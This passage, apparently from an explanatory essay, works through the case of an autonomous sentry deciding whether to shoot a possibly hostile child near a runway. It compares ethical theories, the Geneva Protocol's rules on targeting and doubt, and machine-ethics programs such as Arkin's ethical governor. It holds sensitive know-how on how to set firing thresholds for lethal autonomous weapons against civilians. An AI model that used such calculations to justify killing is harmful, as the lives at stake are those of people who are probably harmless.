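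The 0.9 test has odd results of its own, which the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from the American philosopher Michael Huemer. A program using it could shoot 1,000 children who each had a *p* of 0.91, about 90 of them harmless, but could not shoot one child with a *p* of 0.89 to save a city. The original problem also returns when one person faces several risks. If five warning shots each have a 5% chance of killing the same harmless child, each shot is within a 10% limit, but together they have a 23% chance of killing the child.

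Tarsney's solution is to judge each choice separately and to count the single bullet as two choices if the marksman could also have shot the skiers one at a time. If the marksman can only shoot both or neither, he has one choice, and the risks count together. The sentry would therefore be allowed to fire its shell at the three children if it also had a working rifle, but not if the rifle had jammed. Tarsney calls this kind of conclusion extremely counterintuitive and accepts it as a drawback of the theory.

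### Lazar's alternative to a required probability

In *In dubious battle*, Lazar (2018) thinks that a standard for killing modelled on "beyond a reasonable doubt" faces insurmountable obstacles. He would have deontologists use expected values, as utilitarians do, but with values that reflect their own view of duties. *Duty and Doubt* gives a practical reason for developing this approach. Engineers already build artificial agents on decision theory, and Lazar warns that without a deontological version, "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists".

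A simple version for the sentry needs one new number. Let *W* be the number of crew deaths that count as much as wrongfully killing one harmless child, and suppose that killing an attacker wrongs nobody. The sentry fires when:

*p* × *n* × *q* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

The left side comes from the utilitarian formula, and the right side is the expected wrong. If *W* is 81, an invented figure, the required probability for the crew of 20 is exactly 0.9. For the crew of 8 it is 0.96, because there is less to gain from the shot.

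The problem of the three shots disappears because expected values are additive. At a *p* of 0.95, each shot to protect a crew of 20 scores 8.55 against 4.05. Three bullets score 25.65 against 12.15, and so does one shell.

A large enough crew can still outweigh the constraint. With 1,000 people aboard and a *p* of 0.16, firing scores 72 against 68, so the sentry shoots a child who is probably harmless. Tarsney objects that this approach gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology.

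*Risky Killing* (Lazar, 2017) supports making the formula more protective. Lazar compares two demolitions in which a worker blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. In one there was a 1% chance that the building was occupied, and in the other the worker had heard a voice and the chance was 80%. Lazar thinks the second killing is objectively worse because it shows less respect for the victim and makes his safety depend more on luck. By the same reasoning, *W* should be higher when the child is probably harmless. If *W* doubled to 162 when *p* was 0.16, the sentry would hold fire even with 1,000 people at risk.

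Absolutists can also use expected values if they limit how much saving lives can count. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the value of saving any number of lives never exceeds 100, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but enough lives can justify a risk of up to 10%. This gives the figure of 0.9 again, but only because the values chosen were 100 and 1,000.

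### Taurek and the number of lives

All of these weights are based on the assumption that saving 20 people matters more than saving one. The American philosopher John Taurek questioned this in a 1977 paper, *Should the Numbers Count?* Suppose a supply of a drug can save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. He argued that each of the five would lose one life, just as the one would, and that the five losses don't add up to a greater loss for any person.

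Taurek's argument casts doubt on the claim that the shot "saves 1.45 lives", though it doesn't permit anyone to toss a coin over whether to kill, because he was writing about whom to save. With a crew of 20 and a *p* of 0.16, firing cuts each crew member's risk of death from about 8% to 0.8% and raises the child's to 100%. If we compare people one at a time, no crew member has nearly as strong a claim as the harmless child. That is still true with 1,000 people aboard, which gives a deontologist a reason to ignore the size of the crew.

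Few philosophers go as far as Taurek. If the sentry could protect only one of two aircraft, one carrying a lone pilot and the other 20 people, most of us would find it absurd to toss a coin. Some philosophers try to explain this without adding up losses. They argue that the lone pilot's claim balances the claim of one person on the larger aircraft, so a coin toss would give the other 19 no weight.

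### When enough lives are at stake

Threshold deontologists, also called moderate deontologists, accept constraints but think they give way once enough lives are at stake. Nagel comes close to this view, since he would keep absolutist restrictions unless the utilitarian case against them is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". A *p* of 0.16 doesn't meet that standard. Even when the standard is met, he doesn't think breaking the restriction becomes right. He suspects that people can face situations where every available action is wrong.

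Suppose the sentry's program requires a *p* of 0.9 to shoot, unless shooting would save at least 50 lives on average. At a *p* of 0.16, it holds fire if the aircraft carries 690 people and shoots if it carries 691. With that one extra passenger, the expected death toll drops from about 56 to about 7, everyone on the aircraft becomes ten times safer, and the child by the runway, who was safe from the sentry, is certain to die. If the programmer had chosen 100 lives instead of 50, the sentry would hold fire until the aircraft carried 1,381 people. It's hard to see how the child's rights could explain either number.

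Defenders can reply that sharp cut-offs are common. The law treats people as children until their eighteenth birthday, but lawmakers need not believe that people mature overnight. They choose a convenient line within a vague range. A threshold deontologist could likewise say only that 2 lives are too few and a million are enough. The program would still need an exact figure, as it would for the extreme cases that Barnes leaves to a commander.

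A weight like *W* avoids the sudden jump, since one more passenger lowers the required probability only slightly. But as the table shows, the choice of weight is just as hard to defend.

| Rule | Required *p*, crew of 8 | Crew of 20 | Crew of 1,000 | Decision at *p* = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.002 | Hold for 8, fire for 20 and 1,000 |
| Fixed requirement of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Hold for all |
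| 0.9, unless the shot saves 50 lives on average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 | Hold for 8 and 20, fire for 1,000 |
| Wrongful killing counts as 81 deaths | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.15 | Hold for 8 and 20, fire for 1,000 |
| Wrongful killing counts as 200 deaths | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.31 | Hold for all |

For the two crews in the original case, every rule with a constraint has the sentry hold fire after one alarm. The choice among these rules matters when the groups are much larger or the evidence is much stronger.

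### The suspected attacker and the bystander

So far the sentry has been aiming at the child. The doctrine of double effect, from Catholic moral theology, treats harm differently when it is a side effect. A foreseen harm may be permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the harm is neither the end nor the means, and the good achieved is proportionate to the harm. The doctrine depends on intentions, which a machine may not have, though its programmers do. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) expresses the doctrine's conditions in formal logic.

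If the sentry shoots the child as the suspected attacker, the harm is intended, because shooting the child is how the sentry stops the missile. The doctrine of double effect therefore doesn't excuse it. Any justification has to come from liability or the defence of the crew, and both require the child to be an attacker. If the sentry had instead shot at the tube and a fragment had killed the child, a programmer could argue more convincingly that the aim was only to stop the missile and that nobody wanted the child dead.

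Now suppose that an adult is certainly about to fire the missile, and a child with no part in the attack is standing behind the adult. The sentry's shot will kill both. The shot would protect the aircraft just as well if the child were elsewhere, so the child's death may count as a side effect. Proportionality then requires weighing that death against the number of lives the shot would save on average. Saving 9 lives in a crew of 20 may well justify the child's death, saving 3.6 in a crew of 8 is more debatable, and saving 0.9 in a crew of 2 is not enough.

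The doctrine may therefore let the sentry kill a child known to be harmless, while the constraint forbids it to shoot a child with a 16% chance of being an attacker. The results differ because the adult in the example is certain to be a threat. If *p* for the adult were also 0.16, the 0.9 test would rule out that shot too.

Nagel thinks the doctrine of double effect is useful but too easy to manipulate. He imagines an air attack on a village of 100 people, where the attackers believe 20 are guerrillas. If the attackers kill everyone to get the 20, the deaths of the other 80 look like part of the means. But the attackers could describe their means as bombing the area where the guerrillas are, and call the 80 deaths a side effect.

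A sentry that fires after every alarm raises a similar problem, since about 16 of every 100 children it shoots are attackers. Its owners might say they meant to kill only the attackers, but Nagel would instead distinguish what one does to people from what merely happens to them as a result. By that test, the sentry kills each child it aims at, just as the bombers kill the villagers. The test is less clear about the child standing behind the adult, who dies from the same bullet.

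## What the law of war tells the machine to do

The law of war, much like Nagel, distinguishes attacking a civilian from attacking something else and killing a civilian as a result. A sentry programmed with the law would therefore first determine whether it may attack this person at all, then what to do if the evidence leaves doubt, and then what precautions it must take. It would weigh the people on the aircraft against a child only in the last step, when it determines whether the shot would do excessive harm to other civilians.

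### The treaty and the states outside it

Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. Article 48 requires armies to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, so the sentry's shot is an attack even though it protects a landing aircraft.

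More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. The party list in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, shows that the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified. India, Israel and Türkiye are not on the list. The Protocol therefore did not bind the United States, Israel or Iran as a treaty when their war began in February 2026. Customary law, which applies to every state, still prohibited them from attacking civilians or causing disproportionate harm. But a state outside the treaty can deny that a particular clause has become customary law, and the United States did so for years with the rule on doubt.

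### When the sentry may aim at the child

Under Article 51, civilians "shall not be the object of attack". The article has no exception for attacks that would save many lives. The sentry could not lawfully aim at a harmless child even if shooting the child would save an aircraft with 1,000 people aboard.

Civilians keep this protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Someone firing a missile at a military aircraft is clearly doing so. The sentry may then shoot without weighing the attacker's life against the crew's, because the proportionality test covers only harm to civilians who are not the target. The law would allow the shot to protect a crew of 2, even though the utilitarian formula forbids it in that case, or to protect an aircraft with nobody in it.

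| The child | May the sentry aim at the child? | Does the law weigh the child's death against the military gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a drainpipe | No | No, because the ban is absolute |
| About to fire the missile | Yes | No, because the child is a lawful target |
| Standing behind an adult attacker | No, only at the adult | Yes |

The Protocol does not define "direct part". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a definition in 2009, in guidance that is influential but not binding. Under this definition, the act must be likely to harm a side's military operations, or to hurt protected people or damage protected objects. It must cause that harm directly or be an integral part of an operation that does, and it must support one side against the other. Taking ammunition to an active firing position would almost certainly qualify, whereas trucking it from a factory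 to a port would not.

This category is wider than *p*, which covers only an imminent attack on the aircraft. A child carrying the missile to an adult waiting at the fence might have a *p* close to zero and still be a lawful target. A program that required a high *p* would spare this child, so it would be stricter than the law.

The words "for such time as" also mean that if the child puts the tube down and wanders off, the protection normally returns and the sentry must stop. But an army may attack members of an enemy's armed forces even while they sleep, unless they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. The software would therefore have to determine both what the child is doing and whether the child belongs to an armed force, and a camera is poorly suited to establishing membership.

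### Child soldiers

None of the rules on who may be attacked mentions age. Article 77 of the Protocol entitles children to special respect and requires states to take all feasible measures to keep those under 15 from taking a direct part in fighting. A treaty from 2000, which the United States has ratified, raises that age to 18 for members of a state's armed forces. Recruiting children under 15 is a war crime. These rules mostly restrain the adults who would send children to fight. They also protect children after capture, but they don't forbid the other side from shooting a child who is attacking.

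The ICRC's guidance accepts that even children too young to be lawfully recruited, and civilians forced to fight, may lose their protection from attack. McMahan's question about responsibility is therefore irrelevant to this part of the law. An abducted 11-year-old and a 17-year-old volunteer have the same legal position if each is aiming a missile at the aircraft.

Lawyers disagree about how much restraint the law requires after that. The same guidance argues that soldiers should use no more force than they need, even against a lawful target, and should not kill someone they could capture without extra risk to themselves. W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon expert on the law of war, replied in a 2010 article that the ICRC had "no mandate, no expertise" on this point and was legally incorrect. If Parks is right, sparing a child soldier whom troops could easily arrest is a matter of policy or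 mercy. Canada made it partly a matter of policy in 2017, when its forces adopted a doctrine that prepares troops to encounter child soldiers but preserves their right to kill in self-defence.

Both sides of this dispute would permit the sentry at the runway to shoot a child who is aiming the shoulder-fired missile at the aircraft, since the sentry cannot arrest anybody. They might disagree about shooting the young courier, whom a patrol could stop at the fence.

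### Scharre and the girl with the goats

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, faced a real child in a similar position. He tells the story in Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018). Early in the war in Afghanistan, his Ranger sniper team climbed a mountain near the Pakistani border by night to watch for Taliban fighters. At sunrise they saw that they had very little cover. A girl of 5 or 6 came out of the village with a couple of goats and walked a long loop around the team, looking at them. The team later realised, from the chirping of a radio, that she was reporting on them. After she left, Taliban fighters arrived. The team fought them but eventually had to abandon the position.

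Afterwards the Rangers discussed what they would do next time. They thought they might catch the person and search for a radio. Shooting the girl "was not a topic of conversation". Scharre believes that shooting her would have been wrong but lawful, because she was scouting for the enemy and the law sets no minimum age. He concludes that a machine programmed to comply with the law would have killed her.

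The legal reading is plausible, because passing on an enemy's position so that others can attack is a standard example of direct participation. But the Rangers needed to know that she was doing it. Until they understood the chirping, they had only seen a small child with goats staring at strangers, which a child would do even if she weren't reporting their position.

The law of war doesn't require the machine to kill the girl. It permits soldiers to attack a lawful target but seldom obliges them to, so a program that never fired on children would comply with it. The machine would kill her only if someone had added the instruction "fire whenever the law allows". Scharre's story is a good argument against that instruction. It also shows why programmers might be tempted to write it, since the legal rules are written down, while the Rangers' reason for sparing her was so obvious to them that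 nobody mentioned it.

The Rangers' restraint led to a gunfight and the loss of their position. If the sentry spares a real attacker, a whole crew may die. The Rangers could also consider chasing and searching a suspect, which a fixed gun cannot do.

### How much doubt is too much

Under Article 50, a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 has a parallel rule for places such as homes and schools. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using one for military action, "it shall be presumed not to be so used". Strictly, Article 50 covers doubt about a person's status, whereas the doubt at the runway is mainly about what the child is doing. The ICRC's guidance applies the same presumption to both kinds of doubt.

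Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. After one alarm, *p* is 0.16 and about five in six such children are harmless, so the presumption surely protects the child. After two alarms, *p* is 0.78, which leaves a doubt that most people would take seriously. After three, it is 0.99.

Some states that accepted the treaty have narrowed this rule. Britain declared when it ratified in 1998 that Article 50 applies only where substantial doubt remains and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Under that reading, the crew's safety can be considered before the proportionality stage. A British programmer might accept a lower *p* when an aircraft is in danger than when the child is near an empty shed, though the declaration gives no figure for either.

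The United States went further and at first rejected the presumption altogether. In its original Law of War Manual of 2015, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). Another post in that series quotes the Pentagon's argument that such a presumption would demand a certainty that "would not account for the realities of war". Commanders could act on the information they had, but not on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

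On 31 July 2023 the Pentagon reversed this. Its General Counsel, Caroline Krass, explained in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the revised Manual describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". It also says the law does not prevent personnel from making timely decisions based on a good-faith assessment of what they know.

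The change seems to matter most in cases like the single alarm. Under the old text, a commander could have argued that an alarm that raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.16 is real evidence, not speculation. Under the new text, it is hard to see how information "indicates" that a child is a target when the child is probably harmless. But a commander who didn't know about base rates might believe in good faith that an alarm from a 95% accurate detector indicates that the child is a target.

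Lawfire's *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) endorsed an Air Force lawyer's argument that the revision's presumption adds nothing to existing law and only burdens soldiers. A former legal adviser, writing in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, objected that some doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that lawyers could not tell a commander what degree of certainty would overcome the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, also thought that implementing the revision would cause confusion. A human adviser can use terms like "reasonable" or "good faith", but the sentry's programmer has to choose a probability threshold. If "indicates" means "makes more likely than not", the threshold is just over 0.5, but a programmer who thought the word demanded much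 more could choose 0.95 without contradicting the Manual.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer version of the rule, but it has changed its legal leadership and cut work on preventing civilian harm. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers, replaced the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force legal branches, and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm. In August 2026 the department told Congress that it had "a strong record of compliance with the law of war". Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) disputes that claim. A month later, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting of a civilian-protection group that it had helped to found, according to Allam and Rose's *US absent as western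 powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (2026).

A presumption of civilian status also protects no one when the attacker has no doubt that the target is military. Article 52 names schools, and the American Manual's presumption covers objects as well as people. But the American databases listed the school in Minab as a military site, so the planners may never have had the doubt that the presumption requires.

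### Precautions before the shot

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful, to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. They must also give civilians effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it.

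For the sentry, verification means taking the second sensor reading if there is time. Several states declared when they joined that "feasible" depends on the circumstances and the information available at the time, and little is feasible in the few seconds the sentry has during a landing. But the officers who plan its deployment have months. They can buy the second sensor and fit a loudspeaker that tells anyone near the runway to drop what they are carrying. Most children with drainpipes would probably obey, so refusal would be useful evidence of a threat, though weak evidence if the person is deaf or doesn't speak the language.

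A related principle, the Rendulic Rule, comes from the trial of German generals after the Second World War and is named after one of the defendants. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains that under this rule, commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. An infantryman in a trench can see whether an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, so the law holds the infantryman to a higher standard than a pilot overhead. Taken alone, the rule would also hold an army to a lower standard if it gave its sentry a poor camera. Because the army chose the camera, the duty to verify closes most of that loophole.

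Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to remove civilians under its control from the vicinity of military objectives. An airfield is a military objective, and a fence that keeps children away from the runway would be simpler than any improvement in the software and might save more of them.

Article 51 forbids either side to use civilians to shield military operations, which would cover sending children out with drainpipes to protect a real attacker. But if the enemy does this, the sentry's side must still obey the other rules, so it cannot treat the children as targets just because the enemy sent them out.

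The precautions in Article 57 are less demanding than the utilitarian sum in one respect. Under the sum, the sentry warns the aircraft whenever a warning would lead to fewer expected deaths than shooting. Article 57 governs how to carry out an attack, and it doesn't clearly require an army to break off a landing to avoid killing someone it may lawfully shoot. A commander who wanted the sentry to spare child attackers whenever the aircraft could escape would have to order that separately.

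### The child behind the attacker

The last test is proportionality. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This test applies to the case of the child standing behind an adult attacker, where the shot saves an average of 9 lives in the crew of 20 or 3.6 in the crew of 8.

The crew's safety counts as part of the military advantage, at least on the reading Australia set out when it ratified. Its declaration in the Treaty Database includes "the security of attacking forces" in that advantage, which it measures for the attack as a whole. The aircraft and its mission count as well. Few military lawyers would call one child's death excessive in relation to saving a transport aircraft with 20 people aboard, and probably not many would if there were 8 aboard. If 30 schoolchildren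 were standing behind the adult, most would call the deaths excessive.

Under its final paragraph, nothing in Article 57 should be read as "authorizing any attacks against the civilian population, civilians or civilian objects". A programmer therefore cannot treat the death of the harmless child whom the sentry suspects as incidental and weigh it against the lives of the crew. Because the sentry is aiming at the child, the earlier tests apply to the child.

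This order is clear for a single shot but less clear for the decision to switch the sentry on. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law regulates uses of weapons rather than weapons themselves. Its example is an autonomous anti-tank weapon used where it may mistake civilian construction vehicles for tanks. On this argument, the use could still be lawful if destroying the tanks is important enough, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the advantage. The expected mistakes then count in the proportionality test for the deployment, even though each one hits a civilian vehicle that the weapon selected as its target.

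If we treat the sentry in the same way, the number of lives matters again. A commander who plans for 1,000 alarms with 20 people aboard each aircraft could argue that firing every time saves about 1,450 crew members and kills 839 harmless children. That argument should fail because Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective, and a sentry whose targets are 84% harmless hardly distinguishes at all. With two sensors, about 42 of the 195 children it shoots are harmless, or 22%, and with three sensors about 1%. Somewhere in that range, the errors stop making the weapon's use unlawful and become an ordinary risk, but the treaty sets no threshold.

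### Is proportionality a utilitarian rule?

Winter, who would program the proportionality rule with Bentham's method, regards the rule as already utilitarian. It does resemble utilitarianism, since it compares a good expected result with a bad one. Enough military advantage can justify killing a civilian who has done nothing, which is hard to reconcile with Kant's ethics.

But a loss can be greater than the gain without being "excessive". With a crew of 2, the shot at the adult attacker saves 0.9 lives on average and kills the bystander child. A program that minimised deaths would hold fire, since a utilitarian has no reason to tolerate even a small net loss. A military lawyer could well allow the shot, because the loss is only slightly larger than the gain in lives and the aircraft is worth something too. Other parts of Article 57 are closer to utilitarianism, because they require attackers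 to minimise civilian harm and to choose the less dangerous of two targets that offer a similar advantage. But these rules cover only how to achieve the military aim, not whether it is worth achieving.

The rule also leaves out much that Bentham would have included. The adult attacker's death doesn't count. If it did, the sum would include two deaths, the attacker's and the child's, and would permit the shot only for a crew of 5 or more. The only benefit that counts is a military advantage that is "concrete and direct", which excludes a vague hope of shortening the war. The army can't count the usefulness of frightening local parents either, since Article 51 prohibits attacks whose primary purpose is to spread terror. The same article bans reprisals against civilians, even if one reprisal would deter ten worse attacks.

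The strongest evidence against Winter's reading is the proportionality rule's place in the sequence. An act utilitarian would weigh lives first and use the result to decide whom the sentry may shoot. The law first requires a lawful target, and a harmless child is never one, however many lives the shot would save. The proportionality rule then further restricts attacks on lawful targets.

A rule utilitarian can accept all of this. Brandt defended absolute rules of war because he thought armies would do less harm by following them, and on that view the entire sequence, bans included, might be justified by its results. But a theory about why the law is good does not permit a programmer to replace the law's tests with the calculation that may have inspired them. The calculation also would not match how experts apply the word "excessive", since Statman and his colleagues found that experts could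 not agree on how much harm it allows.

### How much risk the crew should bear

Every precaution that protects the child takes time, and in the aircrew case that delay puts the crew at greater risk. Walzer, an American political philosopher, argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers must not only avoid intending civilian deaths but also take positive steps to prevent them, even at some cost to themselves. A dispute over what "cost" means followed Israel's 2008–09 war in Gaza.

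Kasher and Yadlin set out their position on partiality towards soldiers in a 2009 letter to The New York Review of Books. They accepted that an army must try to reduce civilian deaths, and noted that Israel had warned people in Gaza with leaflets and more than 150,000 telephone calls. But they argued that where a state does not control the territory, it has no justification for endangering its soldiers further to protect civilians living near the enemy.

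Avishai Margalit, an Israeli philosopher, and Walzer had argued that an army should take the same care with enemy civilians as with its own. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* criticises this as a reading of the legal rule. In reply to the letter, Margalit and Walzer said that warnings were not enough. American forces in Vietnam had warned villagers to leave certain areas and then treated those areas as free-fire zones, but some people stayed because they were old or ill, were looking after relatives, or had nowhere to go. An army therefore has to find out who is still there, which is usually dangerous.

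Margalit and Walzer also considered the test of control "radically misleading". An army attacking a place does not control it, or it would not need to attack. If Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, seized an Israeli kibbutz, Israeli soldiers retaking it would surely accept risks to spare the civilians inside. Margalit and Walzer thought the soldiers should accept the same risks for civilians anywhere else.

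Kasher and Yadlin (2016) returned to the argument in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*. They imagine a conscript who asks what justifies the danger of a mission. They think defending fellow citizens is a good answer, but see no good answer for the additional danger a soldier takes on only to reduce harm to people who live beside terrorists and may have ignored warnings to leave. They also object that "some risk" is too vague for an order, since each commander would interpret it differently. They deny wanting "zero risk" and say the choice is between justified and excessive risk. But they also deny that soldiers must accept any risk for civilians' sake beyond what the mission requires, so the additional risk they would demand is zero.

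Their point about vagueness is a good one, and it matters more for a machine, because its program has to state how long it will wait. But McMahan points out that their principle cannot apply to both sides, since soldiers fighting for unjust aims have no right to kill extra innocent people to make themselves safer. At most, it could apply to soldiers whose war is just, and nearly every army thinks its own war is just.

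Bohrer and Osiel's *Proportionality in Military Force* adds a third position, from the American philosopher David Luban, that soldiers' and civilians' lives have equal value, so neither group gets priority. Over 1,000 alarms with a crew of 20, waiting for a second sensor leads to about 72 more crew deaths than firing at once and spares about 797 harmless children, or 11 for each additional crew death. Luban's view clearly supports waiting, and so does Margalit and Walzer's. Waiting for a third sensor leads to another 69 crew deaths and spares 40 children, which isn't justified if all lives count equally. Margalit and Walzer might still require it, though "some cost" doesn't settle whether soldiers must accept nearly two crew deaths for each child spared.

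Kasher and Yadlin, the two writers best known for putting soldiers first, would presumably reject the third check over hostile territory, and perhaps the second. But an army normally controls the ground around its own runway, and in their letter they require police methods in places under a state's effective control. Those methods allow no collateral damage, so at this airfield their rules may protect a bystander child more strictly than the Protocol does.

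## Programs that apply the theories

Researchers have turned parts of these theories into software since at least 2009, when a laboratory in Atlanta built an "ethical governor" for armed robots. Logicians in the United States and France later wrote programs that apply the doctrine of double effect, and a 2025 proposal from Australia uses statistics to set the weights in a moral decision. The developers tested these designs in simulations and thought experiments, so the aircrew case is also a fair test of them.

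### A program that returns three verdicts

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, describe a program that judges decisions but does not make them. For each available decision, it returns utilitarian, deontological and double-effect verdicts, each of which can be "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "undetermined".

The program starts with a list of facts. Each fact can take two opposite values, such as "crew alive" and "crew dead". A decision, which may be to do nothing, leads to an event that changes some of the facts. The new list is the decision's effect. The designers also enter the moral information: which facts are good or bad, which ones they prefer, and whether each decision is good, neutral or bad in itself.

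Under the utilitarian test, one decision beats another only if its good facts are better and its bad facts are less bad. If neither decision wins both comparisons, the verdict on both is "undetermined". Designers can also sort facts into fields, such as people and goods, and rank one field above the other. If they rank people above goods, even the smallest fact about people outranks the largest fact about goods.

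The deontological test checks only the decision's label. A decision labelled good or neutral passes, whatever its effect. The double-effect test also requires that no bad fact be a means to a good one and that the bad facts be proportionate to the good ones.

Bonnemains and colleagues applied these tests to a dilemma they devised. A drone is on its way to destroy an automated missile launcher that threatens a strategic ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, a missile takes off towards a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. It can instead destroy the launcher, which saves the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

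| Decision | Utilitarian, people ranked above goods | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the missile | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Destroy the launcher | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on how the program compares harms with benefits |

Unless people are ranked above goods, the utilitarian verdict on both decisions is "undetermined". The deontological test doesn't distinguish between the two decisions either, because the designers labelled both as good.

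The double-effect test rejects blocking the missile because the drone's destruction is both a bad fact and the means of saving the civilians. This result is strange because the doctrine is supposed to stop people from using others as means, and here it protects a piece of equipment. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger.

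The other double-effect verdict depends on how proportionality is defined. The designers assumed that harm to the civilians was proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. If each harm needs only one benefit big enough to justify it, destroying the launcher passes, because saving the factory is enough. If every benefit must be big enough to justify some harm, it fails, because saving the drone is also a benefit and is too small to justify harming the civilians. Under the second definition, adding a small benefit to an acceptable decision can make it unacceptable, which is surely a mistake.

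The same definitions can be applied to the aircrew case only if its facts are treated as certain. Suppose the child is definitely attacking, the missile would bring the aircraft down, and the shot would prevent it. Under the utilitarian definition, firing is acceptable and holding fire is not, because "crew alive" is better than "child alive" and "child dead" is less bad than "crew dead". The verdict is the same for a crew of 2, although the expected-death formula favours holding fire in that case. The deontological verdict depends on whether the designers labelled the decision as shooting a child or as stopping an attacker.

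The double-effect test rejects firing because the child's death is the means of saving the crew. It also rejects holding fire, because the loss of 8 or 20 people is out of proportion to the survival of one. Bonnemains and colleagues got the same result for the footbridge case, where the test forbids both pushing the man and doing nothing.

The utilitarian verdict for a harmless child is "undetermined" with either of the two methods above for comparing lists, although the case should be easy because holding fire harms no one. "Crew alive" is among the good facts of both decisions, and no fact can be better than itself. Deleting it leaves firing with no good facts and holding fire with no bad ones, and each method then fails on one of the empty lists. Bonnemains and colleagues designed the definitions for dilemmas, in which every option does some good and some harm. An extra rule for empty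 lists would solve the problem.

Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the facts are certain, so their tests cannot use the alarm's *p* of 0.16. To apply the tests at the runway, a programmer would first have to convert 0.16 into "attacking" or "harmless", and would set the firing threshold in doing so.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology built the ethical governor with funding from the US Army Research Office. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that it is generally credited as the first program of its kind. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the ethical governor as a component added between a robot's controller and its weapons.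 The controller proposes an attack, and the governor can block it.

The governor runs only when a human has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. It then goes through four checks:

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? If not, it may not fire, but it can manoeuvre for a better look.
2. Does any prohibition from the law of war or the rules of engagement apply? One is enough to block the attack.
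3. Do the rules of engagement require an attack? At least one obligation has to apply.
4. Is there a weapon and a release point that would keep collateral damage low enough for a target of this importance?

The prohibitions are short logical formulas. For example, the one that protects cultural property applies if the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Under the third check, the governor never allows an attack merely because it is legal. Whether it would have spared the girl with the goats in Scharre's story therefore depends on the commander. If the commander had entered an obligation to attack enemy scouts, the legal prohibitions would not have protected her.

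For the last check, the program takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release point from which it would work. It discards any point from which firing would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected damage. If that damage is too high for the target's importance, the program tries a weaker weapon. If no weapon qualifies, the robot does not fire.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft whose controller attacked every enemy it identified. In one test, loosely based on a real event, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The controller ordered a strike, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The governor also sent this reason to the human commander.

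In another test, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital and a crowded apartment building, with a taxi nearby. The program found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The governor allowed the strike because the designers had decided that a target of this importance justified limited harm to civilians. A utilitarian program would have compared the bomb with a missile that had a much smaller blast but also a much smaller chance of destroying the convoy. This program did not, because its search stops at the first weapon that passes.

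These tests showed that the logic worked once the facts were known. Dennis and Fisher point out that the scenarios supplied the information about targets in advance. Nallur adds that no known governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether an attack is proportionate. The convoy test doesn't refute this, because the program got its answer from a table of permitted damage that the designers made up for the demonstration.

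In the aircrew case, a governor with a certainty threshold of 0.9 would behave much like the fixed deontological requirement. It would stop the sentry from firing after one alarm, however large the crew, and allow a shot after three, provided an order to defend the aircraft supplied the obligation. The search for a release point could matter most in the case where a child stands behind an adult attacker. With a gun on each side of the runway, the program could avoid any comparison of lives by picking the gun whose line of fire misses the child.

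### The ethical adaptor

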